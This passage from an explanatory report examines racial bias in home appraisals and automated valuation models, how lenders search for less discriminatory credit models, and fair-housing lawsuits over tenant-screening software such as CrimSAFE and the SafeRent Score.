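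Guo (2025), in *Racial Disparity in Appraisals*, reached the opposite conclusion for nearly the same years. He compared appraisals of the same house, using homes refinanced more than once between 2002 and 2007, to remove any lasting differences in quality. He found that minority owners did not receive lower appraisals.

| Study | Compared with | Black owners' appraisals relative to white owners' |
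| --- | --- | --- |
| Williamson and Palim | Fannie Mae's first AVM, no controls | 1.0 to 2.1 points lower, depending on the neighbourhood |
| Ambrose and colleagues | A commercial AVM | 0.9 points lower |
| Ambrose and colleagues | The same AVM, corrected | 3.6 points lower |
| Guo | Other appraisals of the same home | No lower |

Guo's design accounts better for features that no database records, such as a poor layout or a noisy street. It does not account for renovation or neglect between appraisals, and homes refinanced repeatedly during a boom may be unusual. The evidence for bias against individual owners is therefore weaker than the evidence that low appraisals cluster in Black neighbourhoods, which several studies have found after extensive controls. If bias against individual owners exists, it probably lowers appraisals by a few percent on average.

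Newer studies examine gender. In *Appraisal and Gender*, Conklin, Coulson and colleagues (2026) found mostly no difference between male and female appraisers, including in how their valuations varied with the owner's race. Bosshardt, Kedia and Zhang studied the owner's gender and concluded that appraisal disparities could discourage women from refinancing.

### Two couples and their second appraisals

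Much of the public concern comes from stories with far larger gaps. In 2020 an appraiser valued the home of Paul Austin and Tenisha Tate-Austin, a Black couple in Marin City, California, at $995,000. They removed their family photographs, asked a white friend to pose as the owner, and received a second appraisal of $1,482,500 a few weeks later. They sued and later settled.

Nathan Connolly and Shani Mott, Black professors at Johns Hopkins University, had a similar experience in Baltimore. In 2021, an appraiser valued their house at $472,000, and the lender loanDepot turned down their refinancing. Months later, a white colleague stood in for them, and a second appraiser valued the house at $750,000. Fair Housing Maryland reports that loanDepot settled in March 2024 without admitting liability and agreed to change how it handles complaints of biased appraisals. The settlement did not resolve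 the claims against the first appraiser, who denied wrongdoing and countersued for defamation.

These are informal paired tests, and the increases of 49 and 59 percent are hard to dismiss. But different appraisers made the valuations on different dates, and the owners sought a second opinion because the first seemed too low. If appraisals vary randomly around a home's value with a standard deviation of 10 percent, an owner whose first appraisal is 20 percent too low should expect the next to be 25 percent higher, regardless of who meets the appraiser.

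A 49 percent increase would require a much larger error, with the first appraisal about 33 percent below the home's value. On the same assumption, that would happen about once in 2,000 appraisals, or about 900 times in a sample the size of Fannie Mae's. Owners whose second appraisal was no higher seldom sue or speak to reporters, so the stories can't show how common appraisal bias is.

A court need only decide whether the owner's race was the reason for the low first appraisal, and it can examine that appraiser's choices. If the appraiser passed over closely matching homes on nearby streets or made unexplained deductions, the second appraisal supports an inference that race was the reason. Without such evidence, a defendant can call the first appraisal an honest mistake.

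A planned experiment avoids the selection problem. For *Faulty Foundations*, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), an advocacy group, recruited interracial couples. One partner met the first appraiser and the other met the second, and the couple changed the décor to match the partner who was present. NCRC reports that appraisers treated the Black homeowners far worse. Two appraisers can still value the same house differently for reasons unrelated to race, so a difference in value is weak evidence of discrimination unless the experiment covers many homes and randomizes the order of the visits.

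### Accurate predictions of a biased target

An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates a home's value without an in-person visit, so meeting the owner or seeing a family photograph cannot influence the estimate. The training target still matters, because a model trained on appraisals can learn appraisers' errors, and one trained on sale prices learns to predict whatever buyers were willing to pay.

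Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, one Black and one white, with equal numbers of identical houses. Each house would be worth $300,000 if buyers ignored race. Buyers discount the Black neighbourhood by 10 percent, so its houses sell for $270,000. Appraisers valuing homes there for refinancing take off another 5 percent and arrive at $256,500. Three models learn from these data:

| Model | Estimate in the Black neighbourhood | Estimate in the white neighbourhood | Errors against sale price | Errors against value without the discount |
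| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on sale prices, with location | $270,000 | $300,000 | None | −$30,000 and none |
| Trained on sale prices, without location | $285,000 | $285,000 | +$15,000 and −$15,000 | −$15,000 in both |
| Trained on appraisals, with location | $256,500 | $300,000 | −$13,500 and none | −$43,500 and none |

The first model is perfectly accurate by the usual standard. It is also calibrated in both neighbourhoods, since homes it values at $270,000 do sell for $270,000. Yet it reproduces the whole discount. In general, the best a model can do is predict

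average price given the inputs = average undiscounted value given the inputs − average discount given the inputs

An accuracy test doesn't detect a model's discount on Black homeowners' houses, because the sale prices used to check the predictions contain the same discount. A model that learns the discount even scores better than one that doesn't. Measured against sale prices, the model without the discount overvalues these houses, and a developer would correct that by adding location or a proxy for it.

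Bias that appraisers add is easier to find. The third model's estimates match the appraisals, but an auditor who compares them with sale prices will see a $13,500 shortfall in one neighbourhood. The auditor can't find the other $30,000 from prices alone. Estimating it takes a study like that of Perry and colleagues, and such studies involve disputes over controls.

Appraisals can also affect sale prices. If an appraiser values a house under contract for $300,000 at $285,000 and the seller accepts the lower figure, the public record will show a sale at $285,000. The low appraisal then looks accurate, and the sale becomes a comparable for later appraisals and a training example for later models. An auditor can avoid some of this distortion by using the original contract price, which appraisal files contain but public sales records usually do not.

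Whether the discounted price is the wrong target depends on how the prediction is used. A lender wants to know what it could recover by selling the home after a default, which in this city is $270,000. Lending against $300,000 would expose it to a loss and could leave the owner owing more than the home would sell for. A lender therefore has a strong justification for predicting sale prices, even discriminatory ones, but no similar reason to predict appraisals when sales data are available. Zhu and colleagues distinguish what a property will sell for from its true value and recommend that research move towards estimating true value, though they use sale prices themselves.

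Eviction filings, the flawed target in tenant screening, are easier to replace. Suppose 10 percent of tenants in each of two groups fall two months behind on rent, but landlords file for eviction against 60 percent of the late tenants in one group and 40 percent in the other. A model trained to predict filings would correctly assign the groups average risks of 6 and 4 percent if its inputs revealed each tenant's group. An auditor can retrain the model to predict missed rent from payment records, and the difference should disappear.

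### How far valuation models miss

Zhu and colleagues compared AVM estimates with sale prices in the Atlanta and Memphis areas. Relative to sale prices, the estimates were on average not consistently higher or lower in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones. The typical error in dollars was smaller in Black neighbourhoods, but homes there were cheaper, so the error as a share of price was about twice as large. In Atlanta in 2009 it reached 64 percent in Black neighbourhoods, compared with 24 percent in white ones.

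An error of $20,000 is 20 percent of the value of a $100,000 home but 8 percent of a $250,000 home, so lower home prices explain some of the disparity in percentage errors. The disparity still matters because lenders set loan limits as a percentage of value. Even if overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average, an owner whose estimate is 20 percent too low may be unable to refinance. Zhu and colleagues added data on the condition of homes and used machine learning to analyse the errors, but still found larger percentage errors in Black neighbourhoods.

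Opinion is divided on whether AVMs should be used to check appraisers' work. According to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*, the valuation company Veros saw its results as evidence that AVMs could flag unfair appraisals. Urban Institute researchers, including Neal and Zhu, accepted that AVMs tend to be less biased than appraisals but doubted that they would close the racial gap. Although Veros has a commercial interest in the answer, an AVM trained on sale prices is a reasonable check on an individual appraiser, provided nobody treats it as a neutral measure of a neighbourhood's worth.

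With property taxes, an estimate that is too high harms the owner, rather than one that is too low. Local officials called assessors estimate each home's value, and the tax is roughly proportional to the estimate. When assessors have little data, their estimates move towards the local average, as the second model's did, so cheap homes are overtaxed. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, examined 26 million sales and found that 98 percent of counties taxed cheaper homes at a higher effective rate.

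The researchers then tested whether better data would help. In 1,619 counties, they added neighbourhood census data such as income, education and household structure, but not race, to a model based on existing assessments. Accuracy and fairness changed significantly in 238 counties, and both improved in 229 of those. Assessed values fell on average where more than about 30 percent of residents were Black, which would lower tax bills there.

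Adding census data to a tax assessment model helps owners whose homes are assessed for more than they could sell for. But the fairness measure compares assessments with sale prices, so a model scores as fairer when it more precisely reproduces a racial discount in those prices. If a mortgage lender used the same census data, the lower estimates could reduce how much owners in the discounted neighbourhoods could borrow. An auditor therefore needs to know which decision an automated valuation model (AVM) will inform before judging whether it is fair.

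### The federal rule on valuation models

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to set quality standards for automated valuation models (AVMs) used in mortgage lending. Six federal agencies issued the final rule in 2024, and it took effect in October 2025. It applies when lenders use an AVM to make a credit decision about a borrower's main home, and when companies such as Fannie Mae use one to waive an appraisal. Lenders and these companies must have policies and controls designed to ensure confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulated data, avoid conflicts of interest, and test random samples. The agencies added a fifth requirement, compliance with nondiscrimination law.

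In *Six Federal Agencies Wrote a Rule for AI Home Appraisals*, Chen (2026) criticises the rule for not prescribing a test for that requirement. The choice of test could decide whether a model passes. The models that Zhu and colleagues studied would probably pass a check for systematic undervaluation but fail one for equal percentage errors. Neither check would detect a discount in the sale prices themselves. A lender could at least combine two of the requirements by drawing its random samples from neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups and reporting both measures for each.

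Federal policy on racial bias by human appraisers has weakened since 2021, when the Biden administration created a task force of thirteen agencies to study the problem. In March 2025 HUD withdrew several appraisal policies for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, including its procedures for borrowers who ask a lender to reconsider a valuation. The National Fair Housing Alliance reports that federal attempts to cut funding have forced some private fair housing groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services. Homeowners who suspect an appraiser of bias often depend on these groups for help.

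HUD prefers to pursue cases of intentional discrimination. It could still take up a complaint from a couple who can point to two appraisals and a suspicious choice of comparables, but it is unlikely to do much for an owner whose estimate from an automated valuation model (AVM) is too low.

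## Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can show that its model predicts default well and still lose a disparate impact case if another practice would serve the same purpose with less harm. In older cases, someone had to think of that practice, but the developer of a learned model can generate thousands of alternatives, measure the accuracy and disparity of each, and count how many improve on the original. It is harder to say how much accuracy the lender has to give up, and whether it may use race data to choose among the alternatives.

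### Equally accurate models with unequal results

Suppose ten applicants would all repay a loan, and five belong to group A and five to group B. One model rejects two people from group A. Another rejects one person from each group. Both models are correct for 80 percent of the applicants, but the first approves 60 percent of A and 100 percent of B, while the second approves 80 percent of each.

Many models can have nearly the same accuracy but make different predictions about individuals, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. This happens partly because training involves random choices, such as the starting numbers or the sample of past borrowers, so training twice on the same data can produce two different models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that other models of similar accuracy exist unless the first is already as accurate as the data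 allow. It also argues that a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model, though not necessarily the least discriminatory one. Retraining experiments support this second claim only in part.

### Four ways to build an alternative

In the simplest method, the developer removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity falls, then repeats this for each input. This does little about a proxy formed by several inputs together. The developer can also improve an input instead of removing it. For example, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) note in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* that using gross income can disadvantage older applicants because it ignores the extra value of untaxed income. A lender could adjust for that.

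Developers can also keep the target and retrain with a different random starting point, combination of inputs or set of *hyperparameters*, which are settings fixed before training, such as how many times a decision tree can split the data. They measure the disparity only after training each model, so they don't use race data to fit it. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its case study, calls a search within one type of model "vertical" and recommends adding a "horizontal" search across types.

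A more direct method adds a disparity penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

error rate + λ × gap in approval rates

The developer chooses λ. If λ is 0, training ignores the gap. If it is 0.2, a model with 20.5 percent errors and a 7.2-point gap scores 21.9, slightly better than the 22.0 for a model with 20 percent errors and a 10-point gap. Raising λ allows more errors in exchange for a smaller gap.

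Adversarial training uses a second model that predicts each applicant's race from the first model's score. The developer penalises the first model when these predictions are accurate, so it learns to predict default with scores that reveal less about race. If the scores were independent of race, approval rates would be equal across racial groups at every cut-off. Both this method and the disparity penalty need group data during training, but the finished model can score applicants without data on their race.

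### How much accuracy to give up

Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of its 2,000 Black applicants and 72 percent of its 8,000 white applicants, as in the earlier example. Its developers build one candidate model with each method and set the cut-offs to keep the white approval rate at 72 percent. Accuracy is the share of the 10,000 decisions that were correct, assuming the lender knows how every loan would have turned out.

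| Model | Method | Accuracy | Black approval rate | AIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | | 80.0% | 60.0% | 0.83 |
| A | One input dropped | 79.1% | 61.2% | 0.85 |
| B | Retrained with new settings | 80.0% | 62.0% | 0.86 |
| C | Disparity penalty | 79.5% | 64.8% | 0.90 |
| D | Adversarial training | 78.3% | 68.4% | 0.95 |

Which of these counts as an alternative depends on how much accuracy the lender is willing to lose:

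| Accepted loss of accuracy | Models that qualify | Best choice | Extra Black applicants approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | B | B | 40 |
| Within the current model's margin of error (79.2% to 80.8%) | B, C | C | 96 |
| Up to 1 point | A, B, C | C | 96 |
| Up to 2 points | A, B, C, D | D | 168 |

The law does not specify which row is right. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on consumer protection law, reports that courts and regulators have variously asked for alternatives that are "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or able to serve the same purpose. It identifies three tolerances in use: one to two percentage points, the current model's margin of error, and any result better than that of an earlier version of the lender's system. If the lender's previous model was 78 percent accurate, model D would also qualify under the third.

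HUD has not been consistent either. Its 2020 rule excused companies from adopting alternatives with materially greater costs. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HUD said in 2023 that an alternative does not fail merely because it costs somewhat more. Neither statement clearly covers the expense of the search. Case law offers little help because, as Gillis and colleagues point out, lending cases usually settle or end before a court considers alternatives.

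### What lenders do

Most lenders search by dropping one input at a time, but Black and colleagues found a few that build thousands of candidate models with different designs and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 to 2 percent of the original. One engineer called the drop-one method "old school" and said it no longer worked. Another said adversarial methods had been far more effective.

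The fair lending team can usually only advise on whether to adopt an alternative model. An executive can decide that the alternative is not worth the cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Business units also tend to decide how much accuracy the lender can lose, and some allow no loss. An outside vendor described modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in a measure of accuracy as meaningful.

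Another vendor pointed out that a lender may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, yet reject a less discriminatory model over a smaller drop. This is a good objection because the retraining rule shows how much loss the lender tolerates when fairness is not at issue. A challenger who obtained that rule could use it as evidence.

When a lender keeps a model with a disparity, it typically writes regulators a memo listing the inputs, the test results and any workable alternatives, with its reasons for rejecting them. One engineer said many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of a search, which is different from trying to find a better model.

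### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a search concerns the model Upstart uses to approve and price consumer loans. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students were charged more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the Center and the Legal Defense Fund appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to test the model as an independent monitor.

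Before testing began, Upstart changed one input, grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes instead of their students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes so that minority-serving colleges had the same average as other colleges. It defined minority-serving colleges as those where at least 80 percent of students belonged to the same racial group. If a minority-serving college's graduates earned 10 percent more than the average for such colleges, the model treated the college as 10 percent above average overall.

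The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, but the AIR for Black applicants was below 0.90, the threshold at which the monitor would search for a less discriminatory model. The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), identified an alternative model that would have reduced the disparity and probably met Upstart's business needs. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future versions instead of a particular replacement.

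Under that procedure, an alternative model could not create significant new disparities for other groups or worsen significant existing ones. Its risk predictions also could not be meaningfully less accurate for another group. Upstart adopted these conditions but rejected the monitor's test for an acceptable loss of accuracy.

Model C in the table shows why they disagreed. The monitor estimated a range within which the current model was likely to perform and accepted any alternative inside it. At 79.5 percent, model C is inside the current model's range. Upstart compared the two models directly. Suppose the current model is right and model C wrong about 175 applicants, while the reverse is true of 125. By McNemar's test, the difference is

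(175 − 125) / √(175 + 125) = 2.9 standard deviations

Model C is therefore almost certainly less accurate, and Upstart's approach would reject it.

Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether one model is less accurate than another, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. The monitor tried to answer that question with its range, but a range that reflects only sampling error shrinks as the test file grows. With a million applicants instead of 10,000, it would run from 79.92 to 80.08 percent, and model C would fail even though its cost to the lender per loan had not changed. A tolerance based on lost profit, or on the decline the lender accepts before retraining, would avoid this problem.

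The two sides were still at an impasse when the monitorship ended. Upstart said it depended on lenders and investors who were highly sensitive to accuracy. In the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor replied that a lender would rarely if ever adopt an alternative if it had to match the original's accuracy exactly. Developers optimise the original for the chosen measure of accuracy, so alternatives usually score slightly lower on it. The monitor also found that one potential alternative predicted default essentially as well as Upstart's model, though the model's full task also included predicting early repayment.

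Upstart agreed to search for a less discriminatory model whenever a group's adverse impact ratio (AIR) fell below 0.90. It planned to use more traditional methods for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90 and, citing operating costs, to use adversarial training only below 0.80. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents the company's approach as both fair and accurate, but the monitor did not verify the results.

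### What federal examiners found in 2025

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of credit card lenders whose scoring models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. The examiners, who had better access than an outside challenger normally would, used freely available debiasing software to build alternative models with the same type of algorithm and the same credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

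The CFPB's results are strong evidence that lenders had missed available improvements, though the agency did not publish the size of the reductions or define "comparable" performance. The results also come from credit card models, so mortgage models may have less room for improvement.

The CFPB told the lenders to document the business need each model served, to set a standard for judging whether the model met it, and to use search methods suited to the model's complexity. It also examined car lenders, and some of their models had more than a thousand inputs. These lenders kept any input that seemed to add accuracy, even if it might predict a protected trait, without measuring how much accuracy it added.

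The CFPB released these findings on the last Friday before the change of administration in January 2025, according to a podcast by the law firm Troutman. They are the clearest federal statement of what examiners at the time expected from a search.

### Proving that no better model exists

A failed search may mean only that the developer stopped too early or used a poor method. Gillis and colleagues designed a search that can also show that no alternative exists within a defined class of models. They consider two kinds of error. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of applicants who would repay but whom the model rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share who would default but whom it approves. Their method finds the model f that

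minimises the disparity between groups, subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(current) and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(current)

They limit both rates because two models can be equally accurate overall but differ in profit. Suppose one default costs a lender as much as it earns on three good loans. The lender should approve an applicant only if the chance of repayment is at least 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent. A model that made ten fewer wrongful rejections and ten more bad loans would be just as accurate but would earn the lender less.

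The method uses an optimisation program to search linear models for the one with the smallest disparity. The program also calculates a lower bound that no linear model can beat, so the search is complete if the best model found reaches that bound. If no model meets the error limits, or the best one barely improves on the original, the lender has evidence that no linear alternative exists for that dataset.

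Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three public datasets and completed the search in 14 of them within an hour. In one credit dataset, the original model's false negative rates for people with short and long credit files differed by 13.9 percentage points. The search found a model that reduced the gap to 3.3 points and lowered both overall error rates. Those figures come from the data used in the search. On separate test data, the improvements held up in 15 of the 18 audits.

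The groups in that example were not legally protected, and most of the models that worry regulators are not linear. Finding no linear alternative also doesn't rule out an alternative with different inputs or a more complex formula. Still, the method gives a challenger and a lender a definite result to dispute, unlike a search of unspecified thoroughness.

For random retraining, Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop:

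stop when the expected reduction in disparity from one more model ≤ cost of training it / value of a one-unit reduction

If training a model costs $500 and the lender values a one-point reduction in disparity at $50,000, it should keep training models until the next one is expected to reduce the disparity by no more than 0.01 points. The lender does not know the expected reduction, so the algorithm calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. In tests on credit and housing data, the benefit of each additional model was tiny after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. The objection that a search could go on forever is therefore weak for this method, though a lender that stops still does not know what a different method might find.

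### What a court can conclude from a search

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that reducing disparity necessarily reduces accuracy only for models that are already extremely accurate, so a company would be wrong to object that it always does. In the two-ZIP market, 80 percent of group A and 90 percent of group B repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, leaving a 10-point gap in approval rates. Closing the gap would require wrong decisions for 10 percent of one group. If the groups are equal in size, that is 5 percent of everyone, so in principle any model with accuracy up to 95 percent has an equally accurate counterpart with no gap, though the lender's data may not be good enough to find it.

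Finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally infeasible, but Laufer and colleagues prove that a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find one very close to it. If the law requires a challenger to show a significant improvement, the difficulty of finding the very best model is a weak defence.

Challengers risk proposing an alternative model that looks perfect on past data but is useless for new applicants. For example, a rule could approve everyone in the training data who repaid and everyone who has applied since. It would have perfect accuracy on the training data and no disparity among the later applicants, but only because it memorised who they all were. A complex model can do something similar less obviously. Developers normally detect this by testing on data they set aside, but by the time of a trial both sides may have seen all the data.

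Laufer and colleagues argue that a court should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to be as accurate and significantly less discriminatory on future applicants. Measured results are a fair guide to future performance when two models are of the same type. If a challenger offers a much more complex model than the lender's, the court needs further reasons to trust it. A court could also require both sides to finalize their models before testing them on later applications, although repayment takes time to observe and rejected applicants have no repayment record.

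Suppose a lender chose at random between two models that looked identical during development, and later applications showed that the model it rejected had a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues think the earlier data are the right basis for deciding whether the lender did something wrong. All the data are relevant to which model it should use next.

They also retrained models on two public datasets. In census data on income, choosing the least discriminatory of up to 100 retrained models reduced disparity on new data for every type of model they tested. Accuracy also improved for one type, random forests. In a set of 1,000 German credit records, they found no significant reduction in disparity. Even in the successful random forest searches, the chosen model often did not have the lowest disparity on new data. A lender acting in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later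 turns out to be less discriminatory, so a court should not treat that rejection alone as proof of bad faith.

### When the search itself may discriminate

Choosing a model because more Black applicants would pass could expose a lender to a disparate treatment claim. The main precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of firefighter promotion exams after white candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic candidates. The city said it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that discarding the results for this reason was disparate treatment under Title VII. An employer could do so only if it had a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and the city did not.

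A lender that discards a model because of its racial results seems to do the same thing. The lender's defenders can reply that the Court treated throwing out completed results differently from designing a test. The majority said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity. By that reasoning, a lender could compare models before using any of them.

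Replacing a model already in use is closer to *Ricci*, since some people whom the old model would have approved may now fail. But the firefighters in that case had spent months preparing for a particular exam, and loan applicants have no similar stake in a formula. Model multiplicity also weakens the claim that the original ranking was correct. If another random starting point would have produced a different but equally accurate ranking, the people who did well under the first one had no special right to it.

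The objection is stronger when race data shape the model during training. Training with a disparity penalty could produce a model that uses other inputs as a proxy for group membership and raises some people's scores on that basis. The formula would contain a proxy even though it was the same for every applicant. The lender should therefore run the same proxy tests on the alternative model as on the original.

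Lenders differ on when they will use demographic data in developing a model. Black and colleagues found several participants comfortable using it to choose among finished models, and one firm's lawyers approved this as sufficiently "arm's length". Many institutions avoid methods that use such data during training. Black and colleagues disagree with the view that the law bars all use of protected traits in development, but they found that fear of such a ban keeps lenders using less effective methods. *Ricci* did not involve lending, so how far it limits these searches remains unsettled.

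### The incentive to search after the federal retreat

The CFPB's retreat from statistical bias assessments gives lenders less incentive to test their models and search for alternatives. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could increase a firm's legal risk. If a lender finds model C but keeps its current model, a challenger could find the alternative in the lender's records. Without that search, the challenger may have to obtain the data and build an alternative.

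Federal agencies now describe pressure to equalise results as a cause of discrimination, so a lender may worry that using race data to choose a model will attract more attention than the disparity would. That worry gives the lender a reason to drop inputs or do nothing instead.

Mortgage lenders still have a legal reason to search for less discriminatory models, because the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Some state rules, such as New York's circular for insurers, also require or encourage a search. Laufer and colleagues cite New Jersey's 2025 guidance among official statements urging companies to search. Companies can also have a commercial reason. Relman Colfax expected less discriminatory models to bring Upstart direct economic benefits, though the lenders and investors who funded its loans might have borne some of the cost.

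## How lawsuits over housing algorithms have fared

A company's chance of losing in court partly determines how hard it looks for a fairer model. Judges have let several suits over housing algorithms proceed, and some defendants have changed their systems to settle. But the best-documented trial, over a filter for criminal records, ended in a win for the company that made the software. A later suit against the same company, under a new name, concerned a score whose weights it kept secret. The difference between the two products may determine how far vendors are liable.

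### A shoplifting charge in Connecticut

CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions sold landlords CrimSAFE, a program that searched criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions and reported whether an applicant had a record that met the landlord's criteria. It was not a learned model. Landlords picked the criteria from a fixed menu of 36 categories of offence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which supported the challengers on appeal.

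A 2015 accident left Mikhail Arroyo, a Latino man, severely disabled. In April 2016 his mother, Carmen, asked to move to a larger apartment in her building in Windham so that he could live with her. The building's manager, WinnResidential, ran his name through the screening program CrimSAFE, which returned the message "Record(s) Found". WinnResidential had set the program to hide the details from on-site staff, so the employee who told Carmen Arroyo of the rejection could not see that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. Her son moved in more than a year after the rejection, once she had gotten the charge withdrawn.

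She settled with WinnResidential. In 2018 she and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, sued CoreLogic, arguing mainly that its criminal-record screening had a disparate impact on Black and Latino applicants.

### The statistics that reached trial

Nobody could calculate CrimSAFE's rejection rates by race, because CoreLogic knew the race of about 80 percent of the applicants it matched with a record and of no other applicants. Those data could be used to work out the racial mix of the people the program flagged, but not the share of each group that it flagged. For example, if 300 of 1,000 flagged applicants are Black, they could be 3 percent of 10,000 Black applicants or 10 percent of 3,000.

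The challengers therefore relied on figures for the whole population. The trial judge, Vanessa Bryant, noted in her *Memorandum of Decision on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2020) that Latinos nationally were two and a half times as likely as white people to have been in jail or prison. Connecticut's disparity in incarceration was about twice the national figure for Black residents and three times for Latinos. Black people made up 10.6 percent of the state's population and 29.9 percent of those arrested there in 2016. Connecticut did not record the ethnicity of people arrested, so there was no matching figure for Latinos, the Arroyos' group.

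CoreLogic objected that statewide figures might not fit applicants for subsidised city apartments. In support, it showed that the Black share of the population ranged from 7 percent in Willimantic to 38 percent in Hartford. Bryant answered that a disparity depends on the racial gap in arrest rates, and that these figures did not show whether that gap also varied, but she left the dispute for trial.

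Better evidence may have been available. Landlords sent CoreLogic each applicant's name and current address, the two inputs used in BISG. An expert with those files could have estimated how often the program flagged applicants from each racial or ethnic group. However, BISG's errors would probably have been correlated with arrests, since policing also varies by neighbourhood.

The court was more critical of CoreLogic's justification. The company offered no support for treating a pending charge alone as a sign of danger, and its own expert had testified that landlords should not base decisions on arrests that led to no conviction. One menu category combined vandalism with traffic accidents that caused damage, so a landlord could not reject applicants for vandalism without also rejecting some for traffic accidents.

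### Why the vendor won

After a ten-day trial, Bryant rejected the housing claims in her *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2023). She concluded that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic because landlords, not the company, decided who got an apartment. She awarded Mikhail Arroyo $4,000 under a different law because CoreLogic had refused to release his file without a document his mother could not obtain.

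On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*. It upheld the result on the housing claims for a different reason and reversed the $4,000 award. The three judges held that the Act exempts no class of defendant, so screening companies can be liable. The Act covers anyone who makes a home unavailable because of race, and courts have applied it to banks, towns and estate agents.

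However, a challenger has to prove that the company's practice was the *proximate cause* of the denial, which requires a direct connection, not just a foreseeable one. Following a 2017 Supreme Court case about mortgage lending in Miami, the court limited liability to harm that occurs at the first step after the defendant's conduct. Here the landlord, WinnResidential, made several decisions that came between the company's conduct and the denial. It chose which offences counted, how far back to look, who could see the records, what message accompanied the result, and whether to investigate or reject. CrimSAFE showed users the full record by default, but WinnResidential had switched that off for its on-site staff.

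Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have stopped offering old records and charges without convictions. The court replied that federal law lets screening companies report them within limits, and that supplying lawful information does not in itself violate the Act. She also relied on the "cat's paw" theory, under which an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's report leads an unbiased executive to fire someone. The court said the theory applies only when the decision-maker is a mere conduit for someone else. CoreLogic had supplied accurate information that the landlord had requested.

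That account describes the program's settings better than how people used the program. WinnResidential told a state agency that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic had advertised the removal of human judgement as a benefit. In 2020 Bryant thought such evidence could make CoreLogic one of several proximate causes, and wrote that it and the landlord had acted "hand-in-glove". She decided otherwise after hearing the witnesses. An appeals court overturns such a finding of fact only if it is clearly wrong.

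A case with different evidence could therefore end differently. The court also did not rule on the racial statistics or on whether WinnResidential's criteria were themselves unlawful.

### A score that ignored vouchers

CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions later became SafeRent Solutions, the company that Mary Louis sued. Six days after CoreLogic won at trial, a judge in Massachusetts let her case go forward. Kelley (2023) summarised the allegations in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. The SafeRent Score allegedly ran from 200 to 800 and combined credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions, but ignored housing vouchers. Vouchers paid about 69 percent of Louis's rent and 57 percent of the rent of the second applicant, Monica Douglas. The local housing agency sends that money straight to the landlord.

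To show that the score's reliance on credit history harmed Black and Hispanic applicants, the challengers had figures on American consumers from October 2021:

| Group | Median credit score | Share with subprime scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 725 | 18.3% |
| Hispanic | 661 | 31.5% |
| Black | 612 | 45.1% |

The plaintiffs had no SafeRent Scores by race and no rejection rates. The defendants argued that racial disparities in credit history were not enough, since credit history was only one part of the formula. At this stage a judge must accept the facts alleged as true, and Kelley found it sound to infer that if low credit scores make rejection more likely, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often have low credit scores, a policy that relies on those scores will predictably reject them more often. The plaintiffs did not have to state the formula's weights, because SafeRent kept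 them secret. It also did not matter that the defendants had not created the inequality in credit, because they had chosen to rely on credit history. This reasoning is close to the Fourth Circuit's in *Reyes*.

Her inference was reasonable for a first ruling but could have failed at trial. A gap in one input can shrink in the final score if other inputs offset it. The figures also describe all consumers, while Louis and Douglas sought to represent only voucher holders. Voucher holders have low incomes whatever their race, so the racial gap in their credit scores could be smaller.

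### What the settlement changed

The two sides went to mediation in November 2023, and the trial never took place. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. Of this, $1.175 million was for administration, awards to Louis and Douglas, and payments to voucher holders in Massachusetts who had been refused a home because of their score. Up to $1.1 million was for the plaintiffs' lawyers.

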